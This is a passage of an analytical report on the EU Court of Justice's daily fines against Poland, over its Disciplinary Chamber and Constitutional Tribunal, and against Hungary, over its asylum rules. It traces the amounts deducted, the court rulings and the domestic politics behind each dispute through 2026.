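Kawczyńska also counts 579 days and gives the amount deducted as 557,712,678.09 euros, so 556.5 million euros of it is the fine and 1,212,678.09 euros is interest. Szłapka's figure of 500 million euros for the total loss is too low.

Many news reports gave a much smaller number. *EU court upholds €320 million fine against Poland over controversial judicial reform* (Liboreiro), for example, covers two General Court judgments of 5 February 2025, which concerned only the six of the 11 deduction decisions that Poland had challenged. Poland argued that it had obeyed the Court once its new law took effect on 15 July 2022, so it contested only what the Commission had charged after that date.

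The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* (2025) gives the amount in dispute as about 320.2 million euros for the period from 15 July 2022 to 4 June 2023. The fine for those days comes to only 302.5 million, and interest is far too small to explain the gap. The earliest contested decisions probably also covered some days before 15 July. The General Court puts the debt in those decisions at 63.2 million euros, which fits 63 days at a million euros a day, but it describes the disputed period as 15 July to 29 August, which is only 46 days. The 17 extra days account for nearly all of the gap.

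Poland never challenged the other five decisions, under which the Commission deducted about 237.5 million euros. A state has two months to challenge a deduction, so Poland had lost the chance to recover that money long before the General Court ruled on the decisions it did challenge.

### What the law of June 2022 changed

Poland adopted the new law on 9 June 2022. It replaced the Disciplinary Chamber with a Chamber of Professional Responsibility. The president of Poland chooses the new chamber's 11 members from 33 Supreme Court judges drawn by lot. This was a real change, because judges appointed before the government's reforms could now be members. But the 33 could still include judges who had joined the Supreme Court through the politically controlled National Council, and a politician made the final choice.

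The law also let people involved in a case ask for a test of whether a particular judge was independent and impartial. Judges whom the old chamber had suspended could ask the new one to review the decision.

On 15 June the government wrote to the Commission that the law put the Court's interim order into effect, and that Poland would owe nothing more from 15 July. The Commission replied on 20 July that Poland had made progress but had not complied in full, and it went on charging a million euros a day.

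The best-known suspended judges did return to work. Paweł Juszczyszyn's suspension had already ended in May 2022. Igor Tuleya had to wait for the new chamber, which let him return at the end of that November, more than 16 months after the Court ordered Poland to suspend the effects of decisions like the one against him.

### The reduction of April 2023

On 10 March 2023 Poland asked the Court to cancel or reduce the fine. On 21 April the Vice-President of the Court found that Poland had carried out the interim order "to a significant extent", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Rule of law* (2023). Poland had abolished the chamber and repealed its powers over judges, improved the ways that judges punished by the chamber could challenge its decisions, and made it easier in some situations to check whether a court was independent.

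But Poland had still not done everything the interim order required:

- It had not immediately suspended the old chamber's decisions to let prosecutors charge or arrest judges. Each judge had to wait for a review.
- It had not shown that it had fully suspended the ban on courts checking whether another court was independent.
- It had not shown that officials could no longer discipline a judge for making such a check.
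- It had only partly suspended the exclusive power of the Extraordinary Review Chamber to hear complaints that a judge lacked independence.

Most of the steps Poland had not yet taken concerned the muzzle law of December 2019. The government had abolished the body that punished judges but kept the rules on what judges could be punished for, and these rules could deter judges whichever chamber applied them.

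The Vice-President cut the fine to 500,000 euros a day from the date of the order. Unlike the original fine, this gave Poland some credit for partial compliance, but it came very late. The Court announced the same day that it would give its final judgment on 5 June, so Poland could already calculate that the reduction would save it 22.5 million euros.

### Why the Commission could not lower the fine itself

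Poland then argued before the General Court that it should get back half of what it had been charged between July 2022 and April 2023, or 140 million euros. The law that persuaded the Vice-President in April 2023 had by then been in force for 280 days, and Poland had been charged the full rate throughout. Poland said that this was disproportionate, and that the Commission should have kept checking how far it had complied and reduced the deductions to match.

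The Commission first objected that the General Court had no power to hear the case, since only the judge who had issued the interim order could decide whether Poland had obeyed it. The General Court disagreed and examined the deductions, but rejected both of Poland's actions on the merits. The Court's order of October 2021 had set the fine at a million euros a day until Poland complied in full, and did not let the Commission charge less for partial compliance. Adjusting the amount would have meant overruling the judge who had set it. The reduction of April 2023 did not help Poland either, because the Vice-President can change an interim order only for the future.

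This makes the fine rigid, but it also helps the Commission resist pressure from governments. Kelemen and Pavone found that the Commission had become reluctant to sue governments because it needed their support for its legislation. If it could lower a fine for good progress, it would come under pressure to overstate progress. Under the General Court's rule, Commission officials can truthfully tell a prime minister who complains that they have no power to lower the fine.

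A state that has partly complied can go back to the Court at any time to ask for a lower fine. Poland could have done so on 15 July 2022 but waited 238 days. If it had applied at once, and the Vice-President had taken the same six weeks and granted the same reduction, Poland would have saved about 119 million euros. The reduction might have been smaller, though, since the Vice-President took account of everything Poland had done by April 2023.

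The government that had refused to pay had left office by the time the General Court gave its judgments in February 2025. Its successor, led by Donald Tusk, blamed PiS for the loss but said it would appeal to recover the money, though Szłapka admitted the situation would be "very difficult", according to Notes from Poland. The Court of Justice of the European Union made the situation even harder in January 2026, when it refused to cancel Poland's past fines over the Turów mine.

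### The judgment that ended the fine

On 5 June 2023 the Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in the main case. It held that Poland had breached its duty under Article 19(1) TEU to provide independent courts, as well as the right to a fair hearing under the EU's Charter, the right of national judges to refer questions to the Court, and the primacy of EU law. It also found that Poland had violated judges' privacy by making them declare their membership of associations and political parties and publishing this information online.

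The Court's judgment was only declaratory, so the Polish rules stayed in effect until Poland's parliament repealed them or Polish judges set them aside. Liboreiro overstated the judgment's effect in writing that the Court "struck down the reform in its entirety".

The judgment also ended the daily fine, although Poland had not fully complied. To impose further fines on Poland, the Commission would have had to start a second procedure under Article 260(2) TFEU. Daily fines therefore stop for a government that refuses to comply just when the Court has definitively ruled that it is breaking the law. The Court could hardly have avoided this, since an interim order cannot outlast its case. The Commission could shorten the gap by sending the letter that opens the second procedure soon after the judgment.

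### Why the government gave up the chamber

Kawczyńska concludes that the fines neither motivated the Polish authorities to comply nor deterred them from further breaches. This is plainly right about the Turów mine, which never stopped operating. It is too strong for the Disciplinary Chamber, which the government abolished 254 days after the fine began, although several facts suggest that the fine was not the main reason.

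Murray reports that in August 2021, a few weeks after the interim order and before the Court imposed the fine, Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki signalled that he was willing to dismantle the chamber. The prospect of a fine may already have influenced him, but the fine itself did not give him the idea or make him act quickly.

The government also seems to have given little weight to the size of the fine. It was losing a million euros a day, yet it waited eight months after the new law took effect to ask the Court for a reduction. It also didn't suspend the rest of the muzzle law, although the fine would continue in full until Poland had complied with every part of the interim order. Ministers may have sincerely expected the June 2022 law to be enough, as they told the Commission, but they knew from its reply of 20 July that it was not, and they still let the fine continue.

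The EU was withholding far more money than it was taking through the fine. It had set up a recovery fund after the pandemic, and the Commission made Poland's share conditional on abolishing the chamber, reforming the disciplinary rules and reviewing the cases of judges whom the chamber had punished. The Commission approved Poland's plan on 1 June 2022, eight days before Poland adopted the new law. The plan has since grown to 54.72 billion euros, of which 25.28 billion are grants, according to the European Commission's *Commission greenlights Poland's fifth payment request for €7.9 billion under NextGenerationEU*. At a million euros a day, the fine would have taken 69 years to match the grants alone. The government's actions also fit these conditions better than they fit the fine, because the conditions singled out the chamber. Yet the PiS government never met all the conditions, and the Commission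 released the money only after Tusk took office and promised to restore the rule of law. Liboreiro puts the total released, including other frozen funds, at 137 billion euros.

Domestic politics helps explain why the government backed down only partly. The chamber had become the most notorious part of its court reforms and one of the easiest to give up. Without it, the government still had the National Council that selected new judges, the court presidents the justice minister had appointed, and the disciplinary officers who brought charges. President Andrzej Duda proposed the bill to abolish the chamber in February 2022 to end the dispute with the Commission. But the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, led a small party that opposed concessions to the EU, and the government could not count on a majority without that party's votes.

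The same divisions stopped a second concession. Early in 2023 parliament passed a bill to move disciplinary cases to a different court and widen the test of judges' independence. The government hoped the bill would release the recovery money, but in February Duda sent it to the Constitutional Tribunal instead of signing it. The fine, then a million euros a day, did not persuade him to sign. One month later the government asked the Court to cancel or reduce the fine.

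PiS lost its majority in the election of 15 October 2023, and Tusk's government took office in December. The fine had ended months earlier, so it cannot have put direct pressure on the new government. It could have lost PiS votes, but the frozen recovery money was a much larger sum and a more obvious subject for the opposition's campaign. The election explains the change of policy at the end of 2023, but it came too late to explain why PiS abolished the chamber in 2022.

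### What remained after the change of government

Tusk's government wanted to reverse the court reforms but lacked the votes to override a presidential veto, so many of the laws and appointments stayed in place. Some of the government's methods were also controversial, including how it replaced the national prosecutor. In a poll that Notes from Poland reported in January 2025, 35 percent of Poles thought the rule of law had got worse under Tusk, and 24 percent thought it had improved.

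The conflict over EU rulings has continued inside the chamber that replaced the Disciplinary Chamber. Starużyk (2026), in *Złamała decyzję unijnego trybunału?*, reported that in August 2026 the chamber's president, Maria Szczepaniec, refused a request from a Supreme Court judge, Grzegorz Żmij, to be excused from a case about a judge's impartiality. She held that a July ruling by the Court of Justice could not replace Polish statutes on the matter. Two months earlier, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with European Court of Human Rights judgments, had called on Poland to carry out several that concerned its judiciary, according to Dobrzyński (2026), in *Rada Europy alarmuje ws. polskiego sądownictwa. Padło wezwanie do władz*.

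Poland's experience suggests one reason such disputes outlast the fine and even the government that incurred it. A government can reopen a coal mine or stop cutting trees within a day, but judges appointed through a captured council stay in office for decades, and removing them all at once would itself raise questions about judicial independence.

### Whether fines change what governments do

Kawczyńska agrees with the legal scholar Brian Jack that some states treat the Court's fines as a price for continuing to break EU law. This fits the Turów dispute well, since Poland paid far less than the Czech estimate of what closing the mine would cost. It fits the Disciplinary Chamber dispute less well, because the government eventually gave up part of what it was supposedly paying to keep.

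The argument is hard to test with statistics because there are so few cases. As of November 2024, Kawczyńska counted only three disputes in which the Court had used daily fines, or the threat of them, to enforce an interim order. All three involved Poland under the same governing party. The smallest fine, which the Court threatened over the logging, worked best. But the Court raised the amount as the government became more defiant, and the government had more to lose by obeying in the later disputes. The three cases therefore cannot show what a larger fine would have achieved in any one of them.

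The two interim orders the Court issued against the Disciplinary Chamber offer a better comparison. The first, in April 2020, carried no fine, and 15 months later the chamber was still lifting judges' immunity. The second came in July 2021, the Court added a fine in October, and the chamber no longer existed a year and a day after the order. This is some evidence that the fine helped, but the second order was also broader, and the Commission was negotiating with Poland over the recovery money during that year. The effect of a fine alone would be much easier to judge if the Commission had asked for one in 2020, before the recovery fund existed.

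## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal against the Court of Justice

When the Court of Justice fined Poland in October 2021, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had just held, in two rulings, that the EU had no authority over how Poland runs its courts. The tribunal has 15 judges and decides whether Polish laws comply with the constitution. Its rulings did not stop the Commission from collecting the fine by deduction, and the General Court did not accept that the first ruling cancelled the debt. The rulings mattered more inside Poland, where they gave ministers a legal reason to disobey the Court of Justice and forbade judges to do what EU law required.

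The Court of Justice condemned both rulings in December 2025. By then Poland had a government that agreed with the Court, but a year later it still had not managed to pass a law to carry out the judgment.

### Three seats and a disputed presidency

Poland's parliament elects the tribunal's judges, who then take an oath before the president of Poland. *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?* (Szczerbiak, 2026) traces the conflict to late 2015, when a centrist government in its last weeks in power had parliament elect five judges to seats due to fall vacant in November and December. PiS then won the election, refused to recognise any of the five and elected five others, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in.

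The tribunal, where judges appointed earlier still had a majority, ruled in December 2015 that each side was partly wrong. Under the constitution, the parliament that is sitting when a seat falls vacant must fill it. The old parliament had therefore lawfully filled three of the seats, and the new one could fill the other two. Duda never swore in the three lawful judges. Three PiS appointees, whom Poles call the understudies, sat in their place. Polskie Radio's *EU court rules Poland's Constitutional Tribunal lacks independence* (2025) names them as Henryk Cioch, Lech Morawski and Mariusz Muszyński.

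A year later the tribunal needed a new president. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025), the judges' assembly met on the same day it was called, with one judge absent. Eight of the 14 judges present refused to vote until the fifteenth could attend. The other six, including the three understudies, put forward candidates without the majority the constitution required, and Duda appointed one of those candidates, Julia Przyłębska. As more seats fell vacant, PiS filled those too.

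### The two rulings of 2021

The tribunal's first ruling, P 7/20, came on 14 July 2021 and concerned the Court of Justice's first interim order against the Disciplinary Chamber, from April 2020. According to *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (Wahl, 2026), the tribunal held that the member states had never given the EU power over the organisation of their courts, and that the order violated Poland's constitutional identity, meaning the core of the constitution that no treaty may touch. It concluded that the Court had acted ultra vires, or beyond its powers, so the order had no effect in Poland. On the same day, the Court's Vice-President issued the second, broader interim order, which Poland was later fined for ignoring.

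Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki requested the second ruling, K 3/21. The Court of Justice had held in March 2021 that Polish judges may examine whether the government appointed other judges lawfully, and confirmed this on 6 October. The next day the tribunal ruled that parts of Articles 1, 2, 4 and 19 TEU, as the Court interprets them, are unconstitutional. The Court had relied on a sentence in Article 19 to hold that each state must keep its courts independent.

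Suppose someone who lost a lawsuit in Kraków appeals because the judge got her post through the politically controlled National Council of the Judiciary. EU law requires the appeal judge to examine her appointment, but K 3/21 forbids it. A disciplinary officer can charge him under the muzzle law of 2019 if he follows the Court of Justice. He faces no personal penalty for following the tribunal, because any fine falls on the state, so even a judge who is sure that the Court is right has a strong reason to obey the tribunal.

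The tribunal had said that Poland need not obey the Court's orders, but the government could still make concessions. In June 2022, eight months after K 3/21, parliament abolished the Disciplinary Chamber. A government with a friendly constitutional court can cite that court's rulings to justify resistance and still find a way around them if it decides to settle.

### The case for national review

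The two rulings have a serious argument behind them. Under Article 5 TEU the EU has only the powers that its members have conferred on it. If the Court of Justice alone decides how far those powers reach, it can extend them by interpretation, and no one can stop it. Poland could point to the Court's recent readings of two articles that Poland had ratified years before. In 2017 the Court read a power to impose daily fines into Article 279 TFEU, and in 2018 it read a duty covering practically every national court into Article 19 TEU. A parliament can amend an ordinary statute if it dislikes how a court reads it, but changing an EU treaty takes the agreement of all 27 governments.

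The constitutional argument is that a government signs treaties under powers its constitution gives it, so it cannot hand over more than the constitution allows. On this basis, the Brussels Signal opinion article *Top Polish lawyer warns EU court seizes power over Constitutional Tribunal* (2025) accuses the Court of claiming final authority over matters that Poland never transferred.

Courts in other member states had also claimed a right of review. The Czech Constitutional Court rejected a Court of Justice judgment on pensions in 2012, and Denmark's Supreme Court declined to follow one on age discrimination in 2016. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has asserted since 1993 that it may check whether EU institutions stay within their powers. In May 2020 it held that the European Central Bank had not properly justified a large bond-buying programme, and that the Court of Justice had exceeded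 its powers by approving it. The Commission opened an infringement case against Germany in June 2021 but closed it that December, after the German government promised to respect the primacy of EU law. In the same month the Commission opened its case against Poland over the Polish tribunal's two rulings.

The German and Polish courts had behaved differently, though that timing looks like a double standard. The German judges first referred the question to the Court of Justice and waited for its answer. They say they will step in only when the EU has clearly and seriously exceeded its powers. They objected to a single programme, which continued after the central bank supplied its reasons. The Polish tribunal never asked the Court anything, as Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* points out, and it rejected parts of the treaty itself.

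The tribunal's own earlier case law is also awkward for the Polish argument. In 2005, when it upheld Poland's EU accession treaty, the tribunal said that the constitution ranked above EU law, but that if the two really conflicted, Poland would have to amend its constitution, persuade the EU to change the rule or leave. In 2021 the government did none of these, and kept the benefits of membership while refusing to carry out the Court's orders.

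### The judgment in C-448/23

The Commission decided to sue on 15 February 2023, 16 months after the tribunal's K 3/21 ruling, and the Court of Justice gave judgment on 18 December 2025, 34 months later. Diritti Comparati blames the Commission for part of the delay because it did nothing about the tribunal's independence until the tribunal challenged the primacy of EU law. The European Court of Human Rights had found in 2021, in *Xero Flor*, that one of the understudies was not a lawful judge. The Court of Justice ruled on the same appointments ten years after they were made, by which time the understudies' nine-year terms would have run out.

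Donald Tusk's government withdrew Poland's defence and accepted all the Commission's complaints. The Court decided the case anyway, because a state's admission does not establish that it has broken EU law.

The Court held that the primacy of EU law requires every national authority, including constitutional courts, to give that law full effect. The tribunal had put Poland in breach by telling Polish judges to disregard Article 19 and the interim orders. The Court also extended its rule against weakening the protection of the rule of law to cover the case law of national courts as well as legislation.

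Poland's tribunal had relied on constitutional identity, and Article 4(2) TEU does require the EU to respect its members' national identities. The Court replied that this article has the same rank as Article 2, on the EU's values. Poland freely accepted those values when it joined and cannot use its identity to escape them. Dean Spielmann, the Advocate General in the case, had argued that countries join the EU by choice and must follow its rules once they do.

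The Court of Justice agreed with Poland's tribunal that the EU has only the powers its members have conferred. But it reasoned that deciding where those powers end requires interpreting the treaties, and only the EU's courts can do so with binding effect. A national court with doubts about those limits must refer the question to the Court of Justice. This reasoning rules out the German court's claim as well as the Polish one.

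Finally, the Court found that Poland had broken fundamental rules of its own law when it appointed the three judges in 2015 and the tribunal's president in 2016, and that the tribunal was therefore not an independent and impartial court established by law. The finding rests partly on what the tribunal itself ruled in December 2015, before PiS controlled it. Because the Court of Justice was upholding Polish constitutional law here, this part of the judgment is the hardest to dismiss as an attack on Polish sovereignty.

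In other cases the Court has said that the decisions of a body that is not an independent court may count as void. In this judgment it did not say whether that applies to the tribunal's ten years of rulings.

The tribunal said the same day that the judgment rested on the false premise that EU law ranks above Polish law, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025). Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Beata Szydło, a former PiS prime minister, called the ruling a usurpation, while justice minister Waldemar Żurek said it obliged the state to rebuild the tribunal.

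### Whether a court can settle a dispute over its own powers

The Court of Justice reasons from its own reading of the treaties and the tribunal from its own reading of Poland's constitution, and each rejects the other's premise. A further judgment from either court cannot persuade someone who denies that court's authority.

International courts, though, normally decide how far their own powers reach. The statute of the International Court of Justice gives that court the final decision on whether it has jurisdiction. Without such a rule, any state about to lose a case could end it by objecting to the court's jurisdiction. In the EU, 27 constitutional courts would also set different limits on the Court of Justice's powers, and a duty hardly binds a state if the state's own judges can release it.

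An outside check on the Court of Justice can still be useful. The Court knows that German judges may refuse to follow it, which gives it a reason to explain its rulings carefully and may have made it more cautious over the years. But the check works only if the national court is independent of its government. Both courts in this dispute were judging their own powers, but the Court of Justice has judges from 27 countries, whereas Morawiecki put his question to a tribunal that his own party had filled. The tribunal's lack of independence is a better reason to disregard its rulings than the Court's sweeping claim that no national court may ever review the EU's powers.

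The judgment legally settles the matter for the EU's institutions and for governments that accept the Court's authority, but it had little to do with what changed in Poland. The Commission could collect the fine because it held the money, and Poland stopped defending the tribunal because voters had replaced the government. In *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (2025), written for Verfassungsblog two days after the judgment, the Polish legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski called the primacy question moot because no one took the tribunal seriously any more.

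### A government that wants to comply

The tribunal could still block reform, so Sadurski dismissed it too quickly. In 2024 Tusk's majority passed a law to rebuild it, but Duda sent the law to the tribunal for review instead of signing it. The judges whose legitimacy was in question therefore ruled on parliament's attempt to resolve the problem, and they found the law unconstitutional.

The government therefore tried to do without the tribunal. It refused to publish the tribunal's rulings and at first did not fill vacant seats. The tribunal's budget was also cut, and Polskie Radio reported that its judges had gone unpaid for months, even though the tribunal had declared the cuts unconstitutional.

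In 2026 the government changed course and began to fill the seats. On 13 March parliament elected six judges, according to I-CONnect's *The decision of the Polish Constitutional Tribunal about the principles and procedure*. President Karol Nawrocki, who had succeeded Duda in August 2025 with the support of PiS, swore in two and refused the other four, who took their oath in parliament instead. Bogdan Święczkowski, the tribunal's president and a former member of the PiS government, turned the four away when they arrived for work in April, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court rejects four new judges amid standoff* (2026). In May the tribunal ruled that the president of Poland has no duty to swear in the judges parliament elects.

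By September parliament had elected eight judges, and Nawrocki had refused five. The fifth he refused was Maciej Berek, a minister under Tusk until August. The law that Tusk's majority passed in 2024 would have barred him, because it excluded anyone who had been a politician in the previous four years (Notes from Poland, *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge*, 2026).

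On 30 October the eight judges entered the tribunal under state escort while protesters gathered at the gates. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five whom Nawrocki had refused, took charge as the judge with the longest experience and suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month. She then called an assembly, which needs two thirds of the judges, or ten of the full 15. Her supporters left the two suspended judges and the last understudy out of the count, so the eight made up exactly two thirds of the remaining 12. Nawrocki broke off a trip to Senegal and entered the building that night to condemn the takeover.

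In late November the new leadership extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months. He rejected the decision as the work of "robed usurpers" (Notes from Poland, *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice*, 2026). On 4 December Korwin-Piotrowska set out plans to reorganise the tribunal and clear 1,200 cases, starting with the oldest (Euronews, *Πολωνικό Συνταγματικό Δικαστήριο*, 2026). No reform law has taken effect, and two people claim to be the tribunal's rightful head.

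It is unclear whether the new tribunal would pass the test that the old one failed. The 2026 elections of judges have a stronger legal basis than those of December 2015, because the seats were empty and no one else had a claim to them. Jaraczewski (2026), in *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice*, regards the oath as largely ceremonial and the judges as duly elected. The takeover is harder to defend. The assembly had enough members only if the suspensions were valid, and the judge who ordered them had not taken the oath before the president. In its December 2025 judgment, the Court of Justice objected to Przyłębska's appointment for much the same reason, that too few judges had supported it. A future PiS government could refuse to recognise the new judges on grounds that Tusk's ministers have used themselves. The European Centre for Law and Justice, a conservative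 advocacy group, complains in *The rule of law à la carte* that the Commission has stayed silent because it prefers the people now in charge.

### The 3,000 judges

The ordinary courts present a larger problem. About 3,000 of Poland's roughly 10,000 judges got their posts through the National Council of the Judiciary after politicians took control of it. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a law that would have let judges elect the council's judicial members again (Rzeczpospolita, *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?*, 2026). On 30 November he vetoed a second law, which dealt with the 3,000 judges and their past rulings (Notes from Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026). It would have removed some of the judges from office and returned others to their previous posts. For now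 all of them remain judges, and anyone who loses a case before one has a possible ground for challenging the result.

Nawrocki's stated reason was that the constitution protects judges from removal and that an ordinary law cannot undo their appointments collectively (Nasz Dziennik's *Prezydent* (2026)). The president has a political interest in keeping these judges, but his objection has some merit. When PiS tried to push out Supreme Court judges, the Court of Justice demanded a compelling reason. A government that wants to remove or demote thousands of judges has to meet the same test and show that it is not doing the same thing for its own side. It can argue that these judges were never lawfully appointed, but that argument is much weaker for someone who took a first job in a district court and had no other way to become a judge than for a politically chosen member of the Supreme Court,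 where it is strong.

PiS took control of the tribunal with only an ordinary majority in parliament and a cooperative president. Reversing that requires the same two things, and Poles elect parliament and the president separately. In 2015 Duda kept three lawfully elected judges off the tribunal by refusing to swear them in, and in 2026 Nawrocki refused to swear in judges elected to replace the PiS majority there. The governing coalition lacks the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, and its members disagree about how far to go. Nawrocki's term runs until 2030, and the next parliamentary election is due in 2027.

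Poland has not carried out the December 2025 judgment, so the Commission could now bring a second case under Article 260(2) TFEU and ask for a fine. Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026) reports that some Polish judges expect heavy fines after the latest veto. A fine is meant to make a government want to comply, but this government already wants to. Tusk's ministers would have to find the money in the budget they manage, while President Nawrocki, who decides whether to sign or veto bills, would not. Ministers might use the fine to blame Nawrocki, but PiS could just as easily use it against Brussels. Wahl thinks a fine would work against the government's efforts to restore the courts.

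## Hungary's asylum fine: 200 million euros and a million a day since 2024

In June 2024 the Court of Justice fined Hungary 200 million euros, plus a million euros a day, for ignoring a judgment on its treatment of asylum seekers. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán refused to pay and kept the asylum rules. Voters removed him in April 2026, but his successor, Péter Magyar, has also promised to keep migrants out. The daily fine was still running in December, after more than 900 days, compared with 579 for Poland's fine over its Disciplinary Chamber. The case shows that even a heavy fine can run for years without securing compliance when the policy it targets is popular.

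### The judgment of December 2020

Hungary built a fence on its border with Serbia and adopted special asylum rules that apply whenever the government declares a "crisis situation caused by mass immigration". It declared one for the whole country in March 2016 and has kept extending it.

On 17 December 2020, in case C-808/18, the Court found that Hungary had broken EU law in four ways:

- People arriving from Serbia could apply for asylum only inside two transit zones on the border, at Röszke and Tompa, and officials let very few of them in each day.
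- Hungary detained nearly all applicants in these zones without the safeguards that EU law requires.
- Police took people who were in the country illegally to a narrow strip of land beyond the fence, without a written decision or a chance to appeal. From there they could in effect only go to Serbia.
- Hungarian law did not make clear on what conditions rejected applicants could stay in the country while they appealed.

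The judgment did not require Hungary to take down the fence. EU law allowed states to examine some asylum claims at the border, as long as they let in any applicant whose claim they had not decided within four weeks.

### What Hungary changed and what it kept

Hungary had closed the transit zones in May 2020, after an earlier ruling and before the December judgment. That ended the detention, but the government did little about the other three breaches.

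| Breach found in 2020 | What Hungary did | Daily fine from June 2024 (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no access to the asylum procedure | Closed the zones but required most applicants to start at an embassy abroad | 900,000, together with the right to stay |
| Detention in the transit zones | Ended it by closing the zones | none |
| Removal across the fence without a procedure | Kept the rule | 100,000 |
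| Unclear right to stay during an appeal | Kept the rule | included in the 900,000 |

Closing the zones made it even harder to apply for asylum. Under a law passed in June 2020, an Afghan who reached the Hungarian fence had to go to the embassy in Belgrade, declare an intention to seek asylum and wait for a travel document before she could enter Hungary and apply. Zsiros, in *Hungary's Magyar demands migration fine refund from EU*, reports that Hungary rejected the vast majority of these requests. In June 2023 the Court ruled that the embassy procedure also broke EU law, but Hungary kept it.

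Police have applied the removal rule throughout Hungary since 2017. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, says police can send people to Serbia even if those people came through Romania or landed at an airport, and that they make no exception for children, pregnant women or the sick (Bódog 2026, *Még idén megállapodna Magyar Péter a napi 1 millió eurós uniós kényszerítő*).

The government said the judgment put it in a "constitutional dilemma". In February 2021 it asked Hungary's Constitutional Court whether the country could carry out an EU obligation that might let illegal migrants stay indefinitely, and it told the Commission to wait for the answer. In December the Constitutional Court held that Hungary could act for itself where the EU failed to use a shared power effectively, and that the right to decide who makes up its population was part of its constitutional identity.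 It did not declare the EU judgment void, whereas Poland's tribunal had declared an interim order void that July.

The Commission brought its second case, C-123/22, in February 2022, then had it suspended from April to September. The Court gave judgment on 13 June 2024, which was 1,274 days after the first judgment.

### From seven million euros to 200 million

The Commission had rated the breach at 13 on its scale of 20 and used its formula to request a modest sanction. The Court imposed far more, as Barrett points out in *Introductory Note to Case C-123/22, Comm'n v. Hung. (C.J.E.U.)*.

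| | Commission's request (euros) | Court's fine (euros) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | at least 1,044,000 | 200,000,000 | about 191 |
| Daily penalty | 16,393.16 | 1,000,000 | about 61 |

The ratio of 191 is misleading, because 1,044,000 euros was only the minimum. The Commission had asked for 5,468.45 euros for each day between the two judgments, or about 6.97 million over 1,274 days. The Court's 200 million euros was 29 times that amount, the figure that Hungary's justice minister, Bence Tuzson, later gave, according to The Budapest Times. The ratio for the daily penalty is not misleading in this way. Even with seriousness and duration at their maximum, the formula then in force would have given only about 75,700 euros a day.

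A million euros a day is also a much heavier fine for Hungary than it was for Poland, whose economy is about four times as large.

The Court divided the daily penalty between the breaches, which it had not done in Poland's case. If Hungary corrected its asylum procedure but kept removing people across the fence, it would save 900,000 euros a day. This gives the government an incentive to comply in part, but a weaker one than it appears. The 900,000 euros covers two breaches, so correcting only one may save nothing. The removals are also hard to separate from access to asylum, since someone the police take straight to the Serbian side has no real chance to apply.

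### Why the Court called the breach unprecedented

Every other right in the asylum system depends on being able to apply, because someone who cannot apply gets no interview, decision or appeal. The Court concluded that by blocking applications Hungary was deliberately evading a common EU policy as a whole. It called this "an unprecedented and exceptionally serious infringement of EU law". In an ordinary infringement case, by contrast, a state applies a policy late or badly.

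Hungary was also passing its share of asylum work to other member states. People it turned away could apply elsewhere in the EU, where another government had to house them and examine their claims. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-123/22* (2024), this seriously undermined solidarity between the member states. The Commission had warned that other governments might copy Hungary. Each state that stops taking applications leaves more for the rest, which gives them a reason to stop too.

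Hungary's conduct since 2020 counted against it too. It had repeatedly broken EU asylum law, had waited for its Constitutional Court to rule, and had prolonged the embassy procedure instead of ending it. Hungary pointed out that it had never faced a second case over an unexecuted judgment. The Court of Justice acknowledged this but found the other factors outweighed it.

These reasons justify a much larger fine than a state would get for an illegal landfill, but they do not explain how the Court arrived at its figures. Barrett counts twelve reasons for treating the breach as serious, and the Court did not assign a sum to any of them. Fifteen judges had decided the 2020 case, but only five imposed this fine, which included the largest lump sum in the Court's history, and they did so without asking for an Advocate General's opinion. A government told to pay 61 times what the Commission requested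 could reasonably expect a fuller explanation.

### Orbán's reply and the deductions

Orbán called the ruling outrageous and said that Hungary was being "punished for defending the external borders of the EU", according to JURIST's *European Commission to collect €200M fine from Hungary for migrant policy breaches* (2024). In *Napi 364 millióval Orbán csapdájában*, an opinion article in the newspaper Népszava, Rónay (2026) replies that Hungary could meet every condition in the judgment and still keep its border fence.

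That is true, but Orbán's complaint had some basis. If people can apply at the border, Hungary has to examine their claims and let many of them stay during an appeal, and it may struggle to deport those it rejects. The Court answered that a state cannot use practical or domestic difficulties as an excuse, and that Hungary had not shown how migration prevented it from changing its laws.

Hungary missed two deadlines to pay the lump sum, one in late August 2024 and one on 17 September. The next day the Commission began the process of deducting the money from EU payments to Hungary, as it had done with Poland. A spokesperson told Euronews (2024) that the Commission could in theory use any EU payment to Hungary, but that finding large enough payments would take time. About 21 billion euros of Hungary's EU funds were already frozen over rule-of-law concerns.

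Before collecting the daily penalty, the Commission had to establish that the breach was continuing. It gave Hungary until 13 September to report any changes to its laws. If the Commission found the answer unsatisfactory, it could bill Hungary for every day since 13 June, as Telex's *Hungary misses deadline for paying €200 million fine imposed by ECJ* explained.

The government tried several ways to avoid the cost. The day after the offset began, its spokesman announced negotiations to settle the matter without paying, according to *Hungary*, a report by the refugee organisations' network ECRE. The government also said it was prepared to sue the Commission for what Hungary had spent on guarding the border (ABC News, *Hungary prepared to sue EU executive for border protection costs, minister says*). In December 2025 it sued the Court of Justice for damages (Telex, *Hungary sues ECJ over judgment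 on Hungarian asylum rules*, 2025). Tuzson accepted that the judgment was final but argued that the Court had ignored its own rules and should bear most of the fine. The deductions continued, and by the end of August 2026 the Commission had collected most of what Hungary owed, according to Rónay.

### The running total

The daily penalty started on 13 June 2024, the day of the judgment. Counting that day, it had run for 906 days by 5 December 2026:

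**906 × 1 million + 200 million = 1.106 billion euros, before interest**

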